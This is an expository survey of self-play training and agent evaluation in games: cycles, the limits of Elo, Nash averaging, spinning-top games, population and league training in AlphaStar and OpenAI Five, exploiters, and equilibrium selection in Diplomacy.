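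Balduzzi and colleagues allow policies anywhere on the disc, not just on its edge. The policy at the centre ties with every other policy and is the equilibrium. Self-play never moves towards it, because each step is at right angles to the line from the centre to the current policy. Without the rescaling, each step would take the policy about 0.5% further out.

Self-play can also make progress in a game that has cycles. Suppose each version in the table also gains 0.01 in strength over the last, and this gain adds to the disc-game payoff. Version 32 now beats version 0 by 0.27, but version 47 still loses to it by 0.53. The cyclic part can never lower the payoff by more than 1, so once the total gain passes 1, at version 101, no later version can lose to version 0. Whether self-play makes progress over a long run depends on how fast strength grows compared with the size of the cycles, and we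 can't work that out from the payoff against the last version.

### What an Elo rating hides

In place of exploitability, researchers mostly track progress with Elo ratings. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, examined what these ratings can and cannot represent. If players i and j have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, the predicted probability that i wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

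After each game, the Elo system subtracts the player's predicted probability of winning from the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), multiplies the difference by a constant such as 16 or 32, and adds the product to the player's rating. If everyone plays everyone equally often, the ratings settle where each player's predicted average win rate matches the actual one. Because the ratings depend only on these averages, very different tables of head-to-head results can produce the same ratings.

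Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. Every player wins 90% of its games against one opponent and 10% against the other, an average of 50%. All three get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even chance in every game. Each prediction is wrong by 40 percentage points, and playing more games won't reduce the error.

Duplicate players also distort the ratings. If a copy of C joins, with the same results against A and B and an even record against C, then A has two opponents that usually beat it and B has two that it usually beats. A's average win rate drops to 37% and B's rises to 63%, while C and its copy stay at 50%. Ratings fitted to these results put B 72 points above the two Cs and A 72 points below them. This 144-point gap implies that B should win about 70% of its games against A, but A still wins 90% of them.

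Copies like this are common in self-play, where neighbouring versions of a policy tend to play alike. A developer who rates a new policy against a pool of old versions may be counting one style of play dozens of times. Duplicates can also distort ratings when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo gives A only a 63% chance of beating C.

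Cycles also occur among real programs. In their 2018 paper, Balduzzi and colleagues looked at two versions of AlphaGo, one using its value network and one using its policy network, and a rival program, Zen. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo ratings, fitted to results among eight programs, predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues then gave each program a point in the plane as well as a rating, and added a disc-game payoff to the difference in ratings. With this addition, the predicted favourite was right each time. Part of the improvement is unsurprising, since three numbers per program can fit a table more closely than one, but the two extra numbers describe the cycles, which a single rating cannot represent.

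A single rating can mislead even when there is a clear best player. In an example of the kind Bertrand and colleagues studied, player 1 beats players 2 and 3 in 55% of games, and player 2 beats player 3 in 95%. There is no cycle, but player 1's average win rate is 55% while player 2's is 70%, so Elo ranks player 2 first. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the rating is meant to show who will win the most games against this particular field or who is more likely than not to beat each opponent in it.

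### Nash averaging and its critics

The 2018 paper proposed a rating method that ignores duplicates, called Nash averaging. It starts from the table of results, written as log-odds: the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, which is about 2.2 for a 90% favourite and zero for an even match. The method then has three steps:

1. Treat the table as a game in its own right. Two imaginary players each choose an agent from the pool, or a random mixture of agents, and the table gives the payoff.
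2. Find a Nash equilibrium of this game. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
3. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against opponents drawn from that equilibrium mixture.

In the cycle of A, B and C, the equilibrium gives each agent a weight of one third, and all three get a rating of zero. Adding the copy of C splits C's third between C and the copy.

| Agent | Average win rate with the copy | Elo rating with the copy | Equilibrium weight | Nash average |
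|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37% | −72 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 63% | +72 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 50% | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Copy of C | 50% | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

A still faces B a third of the time and some version of C a third of the time, so its rating does not change. Adding a hundred more copies of C would not change it either. If one agent beats all the others, the equilibrium puts all its weight on that agent, and every other agent's rating is its result against that agent. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, a 2019 study of simulated football, used Nash averaging to choose a fixed set of test opponents from ten teams its researchers had trained earlier.

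Nash averaging also works when agents are scored on tasks instead of playing one another. One imaginary player picks agents, and the other picks the tasks that are hardest for them. Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published scores of 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games, and the human tied with the best programs. The researchers suggested that programs had appeared to surpass humans because the collection contained too many games that suit programs.

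That result also illustrates Lanctot and colleagues' objection that picking tasks adversarially can leave agents judged on just a few of them, however much data there is on the rest. They add that the method needs scores that are comparable across tasks, and that the ratings can be very sensitive to which agents take part. Copies of a task make no difference to the ratings, so an evaluator can't give a task more weight by repeating it. Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents, and to combine the rankings with a voting rule that resists distortion by duplicate candidates.

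Balduzzi and colleagues had conceded several of these points. They called Nash "a harsh master", warned that the method is only as good as the pool of agents and tasks, and noted that it takes control away from the user. They also gave an example of ratings jumping, in which three agents form a cycle and a gradually growing transitive part makes the first agent stronger. All three ratings stay at zero until the first agent stops losing to the third. The equilibrium then moves entirely onto the first agent, and the second agent's rating immediately drops from 0 to −1.5, which corresponds to winning 18% of games. A tiny error in the measured results could cause the same jump.

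An Elo rating summarises an agent's results against whoever is in the pool, while a Nash average gives its result against the mixture of agents that the pool's members would find hardest to beat. The Nash average is closer to exploitability, but its opponents come from a finite list, so an agent with an excellent Nash average could still lose to an opponent that nobody has built yet.

### Ratings as a target for language models

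*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Elo ratings are still widely used for language models. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, where users submit a prompt and choose between two models' answers. Developers want a high rank, so the rating becomes a target, and the mix of prompts starts to matter in the same way as the mix of opponents in a pool.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, first studied the effect in a simulation. Each model had some level of competence in each of several unrelated skills, and each prompt tested a mixture of them. At every step, the researchers added whichever new model would get the highest rating. Under Elo, the models became increasingly specialised in skills that happened to be common among the initial prompts, because improving the most frequently tested skill raises average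 performance fastest. The specialisation got worse when the researchers also added prompts chosen for how well they separated the models, a common way to select prompts for benchmarks. With ratings based on an equilibrium, the models kept improving across different skills.

They then rated 17 real models on 500 prompts. Comparing two models on a prompt involves three choices, so they set up a game with three players. One picks a prompt and scores higher when the two answers differ clearly in quality. The second, the "king", picks a model and scores when its answer wins. The third, the "rebel", picks a model to oppose the king and loses points for choosing the same one. This game is not two-player and zero-sum, so it may have many equilibria that lead to different ratings. Much of the paper's mathematics is about selecting a single equilibrium in a way that adding copies of a prompt or model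 cannot influence.

On the original prompts, the equilibrium rankings were close to the Elo rankings. Liu and colleagues then added copies of prompts on which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. After 250 copies, the model had fallen far in the Elo ranking, but it was still first in the equilibrium rankings after 500. When the added prompts were near-copies instead of exact ones, the guarantee no longer applied, but the rankings changed only gradually.

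This is good evidence about how the rating methods respond to duplicates but poor evidence about which model was best, because Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the answers and, the researchers warn, may have favoured its own. The equilibrium rankings also depended heavily on a small set of prompts that separated the strongest models. Lanctot and colleagues made a similar criticism of Nash averaging. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) offers another way to extend Nash averaging to games with more players. Its ratings are always unique, so nobody has to choose among equilibria, and duplicates do not affect them.

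### Spinning tops

Since cycles are so easy to construct, the success of AlphaZero needs explaining. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents the strength of a policy and width represents the amount of cycling among policies of that strength. The shape is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone. It is wide in the middle because there are many styles of intermediate strength, each good against some and bad against others.

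Their case rests partly on a theorem about how long cycles can get. It applies to two-player zero-sum games in which players can send each other information through their moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. If each player can send at least n bits in this way, the game contains cycles of at least about 2ⁿ policies. More generally, for any table of wins, draws and losses among that many policies, the game contains policies that produce exactly those results.

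The proof constructs numbered policies that each begin by encoding their own number in their moves and reading the opponent's number from the opponent's moves. Both then look up the result that the table prescribes for that pair and play to produce it, even if this means losing on purpose. In Go, the players can split the board in half and encode their numbers in the order in which they fill 180 points each. There are 180! possible orders, enough for at least 1,000 bits, so Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any table of 47 policies. Rock-paper-scissors allows none, because the first move decides the game, but it still has a cycle, so the theorem gives only a minimum.

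The proof relies on strategies that nobody would use in Go. The theorem shows that enormous cycles exist among weak policies, but not that cycles become rare among the strongest ones. Czarnecki and colleagues say that this second part of their hypothesis needs measurement.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" measured nine games: Go on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards, Hex on 3 × 3, Quoridor on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, a version of tic-tac-toe in which completing a line loses, and the video game StarCraft II. Even tic-tac-toe has around 10^567 distinct policies, so the researchers could test only a sample. For the eight board games, they used standard search programs and varied how many moves each program looked ahead, from zero to nine, or how many continuations it simulated, from 10 to 1,000. They ran each setting with 50 random seeds and included programs that tried to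 lose, so that the sample covered the weakest play, at the bottom of the spinning top. After removing duplicates, they had roughly 1,000 policies per game and played them all against each other.

To measure the width, they found an equilibrium of the whole table and put every policy with positive weight in it into a first cluster. They removed those policies and repeated the process on the rest until none were left. Earlier clusters are stronger, and a large cluster contains many policies, none of which beats all the others. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling strength and got smaller towards the weakest and strongest policies.

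The evidence has limits. The boards were tiny, and the games did not include chess or full-sized Go. The sampling covered a wide range of strengths but could not guarantee an even spread of styles. The 900 StarCraft II policies came from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting shape reflects that training more than the game itself. The early policies lost to nearly everything partly because later ones had learned specifically to beat them.

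Not every game has this shape. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. The clusters kept growing as play improved, because a strong player has to keep the opponent guessing about where the troops will go. A three-card version of poker behaved similarly, and the disc game didn't fit either. The hypothesis is therefore less reassuring for games where good players must hide their intentions.

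Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, tested the idea on people instead of programs, using more than a billion online chess games. Cycling was again greatest at middling ratings, from about 1300 to 1700, and declined towards the top and bottom. Most players cluster in that middle range, and Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that the many counter-styles there make it harder to improve. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar pattern in human games of Chinese chess. Both studies support the hypothesis in full-sized games, but results pooled from many people are only a rough substitute for the fixed policies in the theory, and neither study provides much evidence about play far above human level.

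### How many opponents are enough

Czarnecki and colleagues derive a prediction about training from this shape by considering an idealised game made of layers. Every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within layers. A learner keeps a fixed number of opponents. At each step it finds a policy that beats all of them and replaces one of the opponents with that policy.

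A policy that beats every stored opponent cannot come from a layer below the strongest of them. It may come from the same layer, but if the learner has already stored that whole layer, the new policy must come from a higher one. A population as large as the layer is therefore enough to guarantee progress. If the learner starts in the upper half of the spinning top, the layers above are no larger than its own, so it never needs more opponents as it climbs. A learner that starts near the bottom may need as many opponents as the widest layer has policies. Ordinary self-play stores one opponent, which is guaranteed to be enough only if each layer contains a single policy.

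This would explain why AlphaZero could train against only its latest network. Its search may have placed it high on the spinning top from the start, where the top is narrow. Czarnecki and colleagues explain other well-known systems in a similar way, but they infer how much of the top each system had to deal with from the training method its builders chose. Their interpretation is therefore plausible, but these examples are not an independent test of it.

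They did test the effect of population size in their sampled games. They began training with the weakest policies, and at each step they replaced the oldest one with a policy that beat the current population on average. Several policies usually qualified, and they always chose the weakest so that progress would not depend on lucky jumps in strength. Small populations got stuck in cycles. Above a certain size, which varied from game to game, training reached the strongest policies in almost every real game. No population was large enough in the disc game, while a single opponent was enough in an artificial game with no cycles. Sanjaya and colleagues found a similar threshold with their chess data.

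The threshold depends on the width of the widest layer. Czarnecki and colleagues know of no simple way to find that width without searching the entire game tree, and a developer who could do that could solve the game directly and would not need self-play.

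## 2017 to 2026: training against many opponents

A policy trained with a single partner may have learned that partner's habits instead of the game. One way to check is to repeat the training several times and swap partners between runs. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues did this with a simple video game in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). On one map, the swapped pairs scored over 70% less than the original pairs.

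The usual remedy is population training, in which a policy trains against a growing set of varied, stored opponents. This reduces forgetting and dependence on a particular partner, and the best-known systems for Dota 2 and StarCraft II both used it. But it takes a lot of computation, simpler methods have sometimes done as well, and policies trained this way can still lose nearly every game to an opponent trained only to beat them.

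### Swapping partners

The main test was laser tag, in which two agents move around a small map and see only part of it. An agent that hits the other twice with a beam scores a point, and the agent it hit returns to a starting position. Each agent had its own network and treated the other as part of its surroundings.

Every training run produced a pair of policies, one for each player, and the runs differed only in their random seed. The researchers paired player 1's policy from one run with player 2's policy from another, and averaged the two players' combined score over 100 games. The results for all the pairings form a square table. Its diagonal holds the scores of pairs that trained together, and the other cells hold the scores of pairs that had never met. If D is the average on the diagonal and O the average off it, the proportional loss is

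(D − O) / D

Lanctot and colleagues call the effect joint-policy correlation. On the smallest map, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On the two larger maps, where each agent sees a smaller share of the area, the reported losses were 62.5% and 71.7%.

The combined score is informative only because laser tag is not zero-sum. A tag earns one agent a point and takes none from the other. The loss therefore means that agents that did not train together tag each other less often, not that one of them is winning. In two other games, collecting apples and reaching a destination, the losses were only 0.3% and 2.2%, presumably because neither agent had to respond much to the other.

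### Fictitious play and response oracles

The oldest remedy is fictitious play, which dates from 1951 and makes each new policy a best response to the average of all earlier policies, not just to the latest one.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. Suppose the first policy always throws rock. If each policy is a best response to the one before, the sequence repeats rock, paper, scissors, and every policy in it has exploitability 1. In fictitious play, the second and third policies both throw paper, because paper is the best reply to rock and also to an even mix of rock and paper. If ties are settled by switching to a different throw, the next three policies throw scissors, the three after that throw rock, and the three after that throw paper. The average of these 12 policies throws rock 4 times in 12, paper 5 times and scissors 3 times. Its exploitability is 1/12, and this approaches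 zero as the sequence gets longer. Each individual policy still has exploitability 1, so a player has to use the average, for example by drawing one of the stored policies at random before each game.

The double oracle method, from 2003, replaces the plain average with an equilibrium. It treats the stored policies as the only options in a smaller game, finds an equilibrium of that game, and adds a best response to it. In rock-paper-scissors, if the method starts with rock, it first adds paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of this two-policy game is to always play paper, and the method adds scissors. The equilibrium is now to play each move a third of the time. The method stops because no response gains anything against that mixture.

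Lanctot and colleagues combined these ideas with neural networks in a general procedure called policy-space response oracles. An oracle here is a procedure that returns a best response. The loop has four steps:

1. Play the stored policies against each other and enter the average payoffs in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture, meaning a probability for each stored policy.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture, with a fresh draw for every game. The stored opponents no longer change, so any standard reinforcement-learning method can find an approximate best response.
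4. Add the new policy to the store and go back to step 1.

The choice of mixture in step 2 determines which older method the loop reproduces.

| Where the mixture puts its weight | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| On the opponent's policy as it trains | Independent learning |
| On the newest stored policy | Repeated best response |
| Equally on all stored policies | Fictitious play |
| On an equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle |

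Double oracle is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, but it may have to add every policy in the game first, as it did with rock-paper-scissors. Lanctot and colleagues also pointed out that a best response to an equilibrium mixture isn't trained on situations that never arise against those opponents. They therefore gave every stored policy a minimum chance of being selected.

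They tested a parallel version of the loop in laser tag, with ten levels of policies in which each level learns to respond to the levels below. The losses from swapping partners fell to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0% on the three maps. The reported drop for the middle map is from 62.5% to 8.2%, but the printed averages imply a drop from about 61% to 13%. On the largest map, five levels did almost as well as ten.

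On that map, the combined score of pairs that had trained together fell from 20.15 to 18.72, while the score of pairs that had not rose from 5.71 to 15.90. That is a good trade-off when you don't know which partner an agent will meet. But in the game about reaching a destination, where swapping partners had done little harm, the score of pairs that had trained together fell from 109 to 90.

The researchers also tested the method on Leduc poker, where they could compute exploitability exactly. An existing neural version of fictitious play was less exploitable than either form of the new method, but both forms did better against a set of fixed opponents, probably because they had practised exploiting particular weaknesses. As with the 50-30-20 player in rock-paper-scissors, the least exploitable policy was not the one that won most against weak players.

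### OpenAI Five's earlier versions

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned the game without human examples. The latest policy played itself in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%.

The older versions were meant to prevent what Berner and colleagues call strategy collapse, a form of forgetting in which a policy keeps only the few tactics it needs to beat its latest version. Each stored version had a quality score that determined how often it was the opponent. The score fell when the current policy beat that version, so training concentrated on the older versions that could still win.

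In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, to see whether unusual tactics would defeat it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Its wins include 3,140 games that human teams abandoned, but it still won about 99% of the rest. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games, so at least one team beat it more than once.

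This is strong evidence about ordinary human opponents, although the game was restricted to 17 of its 117 characters and players had only four days to study the system. It is weaker evidence about the value of the older versions, because it measures the whole system and doesn't compare it with one trained against only its current self.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind did make that comparison with AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II. Two players gather resources and build armies, and each sees only what is near their own units. Many strategies have a counter-strategy, so cycles are a practical problem. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), reports that even fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong agents.

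One reason was waste. If an agent draws its opponents equally from all earlier versions, it spends many games on opponents it beats almost every time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, weighted the draw instead. If x is the agent's win rate against a stored opponent, the chance of meeting that opponent is proportional to either

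(1 − x)ᵖ or x(1 − x)

The first formula favours the hardest opponents, more strongly as p increases. The second favours opponents of about the agent's own strength, which helps when the hardest ones are too strong to learn from. The table shows the effect for three made-up opponents, with p = 2.

| Weighting | Agent wins 95% | Agent wins 70% | Agent wins 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
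| (1 − x)² | 0.3% | 12% | 87% |
| x(1 − x) | 11% | 50% | 38% |

Favouring hard opponents saves time and also changes the goal. An agent that trains against an equal mixture of opponents can do well on average while losing badly to one rare counter-strategy. With the first formula, the agent faces that counter-strategy more and more often until it learns to beat it.

The other innovation was to train some agents only to find weaknesses in other agents. DeepMind compares them to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's faults, and who don't need to beat everyone themselves. The league had three kinds of agent.

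- Main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to use. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against all stored players, weighted towards the hardest. The remaining 15% were against earlier main agents they could no longer beat and against past exploiters.
- Main exploiters trained only against main agents. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league stored a copy and reset the exploiter to its starting network.
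- League exploiters trained against all stored players, looking for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. After storing a copy of one of these, the league reset it with a probability of 25%.

The league had 12 learning agents, covering the game's three playable races. All of them started from networks that imitated human games, and each ran on 32 of Google's specialised AI processors for 44 days. By the end, the league had stored almost 900 players.

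### What the league added

Vinyals and colleagues compared parts of this design in a smaller set-up, with one map and one race. In the first comparison, they trained main agents without exploiters and changed only how they chose opponents. They measured strength by Elo against a fixed set of test agents, and forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its own earlier versions, averaged over training.

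| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against an earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Current self | 1,519 | 46% |
| All earlier versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Earlier versions, weighted | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current self, half weighted earlier versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play came within 21 points of the best rating, but it was much worse at beating its own past versions. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have seen almost no difference. The table also shows that replacing self-play entirely with games against earlier versions made agents forget less but improve far more slowly.

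In the second comparison, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The researchers also compared whole leagues by letting each side choose its equilibrium mixture of players. The resulting score, which reflects how exploitable a league is, rose from 6% to 35% and then 62% with the same additions.

These are some of the best measurements of what a population contributes, but the ratings may favour the full league. The test agents included 40 players from an earlier stage of full league training, 20 of them league exploiters, so an agent that had trained with exploiters faced familiar kinds of opponent. A separate test of the full system avoided this problem, and its main agents improved over time against held-out opponents trained to follow 17 particular human strategies.

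AlphaStar also played anonymously on the game's public server, where its final agents won 61 of 90 games and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Opponents could not prepare because they did not know they were playing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues note that the test did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would resist exploitation over repeated games.

### A very small population

The easiest way to vary the opponents in training is to add one. Singh did this in Territory Paint Wars, the tile game in which an agent's win rate against a random opponent fell to 21.6% without the decline showing in its self-play win rate. To fix this, Singh replaced the training partner with a random player in 20% of episodes. After 12,000 episodes, agents trained this way won an average of 77.1% of games against a random opponent.

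That average comes from ten runs with different seeds, which ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%. But the evidence of collapse comes from a single run, so it is unclear how many of the ten would have collapsed without the random opponents. The agents also met a random player in every fifth game, so a random player was no longer a held-out opponent. The experiment shows that the agents kept a skill they continued to practise, but not that they became better against unfamiliar opponents in general.

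Random opponents were also not enough by themselves. In another run, Singh kept them but stopped rescaling the network's inputs, which left some inputs far larger than others. The agent was soon winning 97–100% of its recent training games, but after 12,000 episodes it won only 12.6% of its games against the random player. This was also a single run, but it suggests that a fault in the learning process can cause the same symptom as a lack of variety.

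### Cases where one opponent was enough

In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence against the need for populations. They suspected that earlier studies had made simple self-play look bad by tuning it poorly. Papers proposing more elaborate methods often used policy-gradient methods, which make a choice more likely if it led to good results, as the weak baseline.

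To test this, the researchers wrote programs that compute exploitability exactly for five games with hidden information: a version of liar's dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each of these small games has between 6 and 27 million distinct situations that a player can face, tens of thousands of times as many as Leduc poker.

The researchers compared seven algorithms in more than 7,000 training runs. Three were general policy-gradient methods. The others included neural versions of fictitious play and double oracle, and a method based on counterfactual regret, which tracks how much better each alternative would have done at every decision. None of these more specialised methods outperformed the policy-gradient methods.

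This does not mean that naive self-play works in such games. Rudolph and colleagues say that it can fail completely when players have hidden information. The successful methods damp the cycling with penalties, which one of them, magnetic mirror descent, makes explicit. At each decision, it changes the current policy πₜ to the policy π that maximises

(expected payoff of π) − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ)

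KL measures how different two policies are. The second term pulls the new policy towards a fixed reference policy ρ, such as one that chooses moves at random, and α sets the strength of the pull. The third keeps the new policy close to the current one, and a smaller η means smaller steps. The other two policy-gradient methods have parts with similar effects. Rudolph and colleagues think past studies may have made the push towards randomness too weak.

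Training can deal with cycling by storing the opponents on the cycle or by damping the movement around it. Damping takes less computation than storing opponents, because fictitious play and double oracle have to solve a whole reinforcement-learning problem each time they add a policy, and may need many policies. The comparison is convincing for games of this size because it measures exploitability directly. It is less informative about StarCraft II, where a strategy may take thousands of correct actions to carry out and an agent may never discover it by making small random changes.

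*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* also favours training against the current self. The table shows how often the best agent won after training against each kind of opponent. An even share would be 25%.

| Opponents during training | Against random players | Against greedy players | Against stronger scripted players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
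| Stored earlier versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| The stronger scripted player only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The agent did worst after training against the scripted player, even when it then played that same opponent, perhaps because the scripted player always led games into the same few situations. Training against stored versions of itself worked better, but the agent spent some of that training on mistakes it already knew how to punish. Similarly, AlphaStar improved more slowly when it played only earlier versions of itself.

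The difference between the first two rows is small, though. Each figure comes from one training run and 1,000 test games, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of two or three points. The order was the same with a second learning algorithm, and the gaps were larger. But each run took less than a day on a laptop, and forgetting might matter more in a longer run. All the tests also used scripted opponents, and nobody trained an opponent to look for weaknesses.

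### Exploiters in Street Fighter

In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) looked for weaknesses when they compared five training methods in the fighting game Street Fighter II. Both sides played the same character. With each method, they trained separate agents for the left and right sides of the screen, starting from a policy already trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent.

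The researchers took the highest-rated agents from each method and stopped their training. Against each one, they trained an exploiter, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, until it stopped improving. The table gives results for left-side agents first, then right-side agents. The exploiter figures are averages over three seeds.

| Training method | Training steps (millions) | Elo | Exploiter's win rate |
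|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent learners | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two learners at different speeds | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Response oracles | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

The league used about 14 times as many training steps as the independent learners, and its agents were rated 600 points higher on the left and about 340 higher on the right. Against an exploiter, they did about as badly as agents trained by the other methods. Since both sides play the same character, any opponent would win only about 50% of games against a policy at equilibrium, but the exploiter won at least 88% against every method. Even people beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at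 the right moment.

A league with its own exploiters can still be easy to exploit, probably because an attacker who arrives after training has more time. In AlphaStar's design, an exploiter stops after reaching a target or a time limit, and the main agent keeps changing while the exploiter trains. The league can repair only the weaknesses that its exploiters find in that time. The later attacker faces a fixed policy and can keep working until it finds a weakness.

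The table shows that a large gain in rating can come with almost no reduction in exploitability, which is good reason to measure the two separately. Population training may still help against attackers. This league was small, with four learning agents on each side and no human games to learn from, and the response oracles' right-side agent held its exploiter to the lowest win rate of all. Researchers have also tried population training as a defence against adversarial policies.

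### When the population is too narrow

Training against varied opponents is most reliable at preventing forgetting. It also stops an agent from depending on one partner's habits, and it can prevent cycling if the stored opponents include the strategies in the cycle. It requires more computation and often slows progress against the strongest current opponents. The benefit depends on how much the stored opponents differ, and a thousand similar policies may offer little more than one.

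Self-play does not automatically produce varied opponents. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might work better, but only for a player who can build and control them. The agent's first attempts with aircraft lose games, so it goes back to ground units. Its stored versions will all use ground units, and training against them gives it no practice against aircraft.

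AlphaStar avoided this problem by using human games. Its networks first learned from 971,000 recordings, and later training penalised them for moving too far from human play. In some games, training also rewarded the main agents for following strategies taken from human players. In the smaller set-up, the full method reached a rating of 1,540, imitation alone reached 936, and training without any human data reached 149, well below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. Much of the population's variety therefore came from people, and a league that starts without human examples, as in Street Fighter, may lack that variety.

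Exploiters added a different kind of variety. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among the stored players, in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million cycles that included an exploiter and only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. If the league had stored only main agents, its results would have looked almost perfectly transitive, and the payoff table would have shown little sign of the missing counter-strategies.

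AlphaStar's original exploiters still missed some weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes exploiters that train towards specified goals instead of searching freely. They were much better than the originals at finding weaknesses, both in the main agent and in the league as a whole. An agent may therefore have weaknesses even when an exploiter finds none, because the exploiter may be searching in the wrong place.

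## 2019 to 2025: games with more than two players or shared interests

An equilibrium policy is safe against every opponent only if the game has two players with exactly opposed interests. If there are more players, or if their interests partly overlap, self-play can reach an equilibrium that works well among copies of one agent but badly with other agents.

### More than one equilibrium

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small game. We can think of it as two cars meeting on a narrow road. The drivers choose at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the table.

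| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right | Other stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Keep right | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both drivers keep left, neither gains by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. The same is true if both keep right. Self-play will usually find one of the two, and nothing in the rules favours either. If many drivers train separately, about half will keep left and half will keep right. Two drivers picked at random then get 2 half the time and −2 half the time, an average of 0. A driver that stopped would get 1 with any partner, but self-play doesn't produce one because a driver training against a copy of itself can get 2 by keeping to the same side.

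The zero-sum guarantee fails here because a driver who switches sides makes both drivers lose. The equilibria are also no longer interchangeable, since the drivers crash if one follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second. Game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the problem of settling on one of several equilibria.

With three or more players, the guarantee can fail even if the payoffs always add up to zero. A player who switches strategy may gain nothing and still shift points from a second player to a third.

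### DORA and Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Only one can win, but players need temporary allies to make progress. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order matches the attack exactly. AI researchers often use the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk.

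Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human games. A player often has more than 10^20 possible actions in a turn, so one network proposes a short list for each player and another estimates the value of the resulting positions. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium for that turn and plays it, and both networks are then trained to match the results. DORA also tries small changes to its best actions and adds to the list any that do better, much as the double oracle method adds best responses.

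In a two-player version of the game, DORA took 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. (An exploiter trained against it still won 86% of games.)

In the full game, the researchers tested one agent against six copies of another. If all seven played equally well, the lone agent would average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games. The "human-based agent" also began with networks trained on human games, then improved its value estimates through self-play while its proposals stayed fixed.

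| Lone agent | Six opponents | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-based agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-based agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-based agent | 2.2% |

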